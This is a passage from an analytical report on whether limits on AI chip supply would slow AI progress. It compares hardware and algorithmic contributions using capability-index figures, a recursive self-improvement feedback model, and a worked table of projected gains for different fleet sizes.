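More recent evidence points to faster progress at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and its 2e21 FLOP of training compute is tiny by current standards, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growing scale can explain the gain. Gundlach and colleagues, however, counted operations rather than time, and only covered progress up to 2023. Their count leaves out techniques that make chips finish sooner without reducing the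 number of operations.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that all use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. Multiplying a hardware forecast by an annual rate of algorithmic progress can therefore count the same gain twice, if the rate came from models that were getting bigger.

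The ECI has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, models capability as a straight line:

capability = slope × log(training computation) + intercept

Its main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that better methods raise only the intercept, and so help small and large models equally. If better methods also raise the slope, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, each tenfold increase in hardware will add more points with future methods than it did with Llama 3.1.

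### Would a ceiling on chips also be a ceiling on progress?

One view is that hardware has been the main source of AI progress, and that progress will slow when chip supply does. Epoch AI's training figures and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments both support this view. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, up from 30 for Google's previous large model seven months earlier. Google's own index put Argon above trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

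Google's explanation is useful because outsiders can't see what went into the model, but it doesn't separate the effect of computing power from that of organisation. Argon also used 62,000 output tokens per task, while GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 for the same score, so part of Argon's result came from computation done while answering.

The acceleration of 2024 is harder to explain on this view, because the index sped up without a matching jump in the growth of training computation. Developers had found a better use for their chips. A defender of the view could reply that reasoning models use far more inference, which isn't included in measures of training computation. But the extra inference was worth buying only once developers had a method that could use it.

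People who think algorithms matter more point to results like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3e24 FLOP to train and scored 4 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, a model released five months earlier that had taken more than ten times as much. Much larger gains may also be possible. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 1e12, far more than the 100,000-fold increase it allows for chip production on Earth. It estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP and supposes that training GPT-6 would take 1e29, which would make GPT-6 100,000 times less efficient than a person if each operation were equally useful in both. Forethought then multiplies this gap by 1e4 to 1e10 because evolution didn't find the best possible learning method and people spend little of their lives studying. The estimate depends on a loose comparison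 between operations in a brain and on a chip, and a high limit doesn't show how quickly anyone could approach it.

If algorithms could keep improving without more hardware, a shortage of chips would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With hardware and human labour fixed, progress accelerates only if

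a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b the effect of AI capability on discovery, and c the effect of better algorithms on capability. With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.7, so each round of improvement would give a smaller percentage gain than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if one more ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure is a rough calculation from engineers' reports, and the effect has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. For now, their result suggests that algorithmic progress would slow if developers stopped adding chips and researchers.

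The loop could also weaken because researchers need chips to test ideas, which those values don't account for. A shortage of hardware could therefore limit algorithmic progress as well as the size of the final model. Epoch AI argues that slower growth in computing power would mean fewer or smaller experiments and make new algorithms harder to find. According to Gundlach and colleagues, small experiments can also miss the most valuable ideas, since a method that improves large models may bring little benefit to a small one, or even make it worse.

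The dispute is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a developer can use 1e28 FLOP a year for experiments. That is enough for 5 million runs the size of GPT-2, more than its researchers could design. But if an experiment must be at least 1% of the size of a 1e27 FLOP frontier run, the same compute is enough for only 1,000 experiments, and only 100 once the frontier run has grown tenfold. In that case, the compute for experiments has to grow as fast as frontier runs to keep the number of experiments constant.

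In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI developers to test whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips. They found that researchers could when they counted total computing power, but that both researchers and chips were indispensable when they measured computing power relative to the size of frontier models. The data cover too few companies and years to show which measure is right.

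Many useful ideas work at small scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a group of common improvements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size tested. Better AI could also choose more promising experiments and learn more from each one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks some scarcity is healthy because it pushes researchers towards more efficient algorithms, according to Long's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Google CEO's latest interview"). But he also said in that interview that every company wishes it had twice the computing power it had planned for, and that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google's AI researchers could have more chips.

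### Worked example: ten and a hundred times the fleet

This example compares two of these views over the four years to 2030. It assumes that training computation grows in proportion to the fleet, which makes the tenfold case close to the central forecast.

Both calculations start from recent annual trends, in which frontier training computation grew fivefold and the ECI rose 14 points. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth is 0.7 of a tenfold increase, so at 8 points per tenfold increase, hardware directly accounted for 5.6 of the 14 points. Algorithms, data and longer reasoning accounted for the other 8.4.

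If algorithms advance independently of hardware, they add 8.4 points a year, or 34 over four years, and each tenfold increase in the fleet adds another 8. If algorithms advance only as fast as computation allows, progress stops without more chips, and all 14 points a year depended on fivefold growth in computation. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is then worth 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 points.

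| Gain in ECI over four years | Same fleet | 10 times the fleet | 100 times the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms advance independently | 34 | 42 | 50 |
| Algorithms advance only with hardware | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Under one view, developers with ten times the fleet would make as much progress in four years as they made in the 14 months to August 2025, when the score rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Under the other, they would make more progress than in the three years after GPT-4, when the score rose 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Under both views, the gain would be 56 points if training computation kept growing fivefold a year. The forecasts differ only when hardware growth slows, so we can't use the past trend to judge between them.

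The first row is probably too high for a fixed fleet, because algorithms wouldn't keep improving at a constant rate without more researchers or chips, according to Cunningham and colleagues' estimates. The second row is too low for a fixed fleet, since DeepSeek and others have built better models without using more computation than earlier models did.

The totals also depend on the assumption that a tenfold increase in hardware is worth 8 points. If it is worth 15, as in the Llama 2 family, hardware directly explains most of the recent trend. Algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on hardware would then add only 14 points in four years, and the total gain would be 29 points with ten times the fleet and 44 with a hundred times. If a tenfold increase is worth 5 points, the totals would be 47 and 52, and the second tenfold increase would add less than five months of progress at the recent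 rate.
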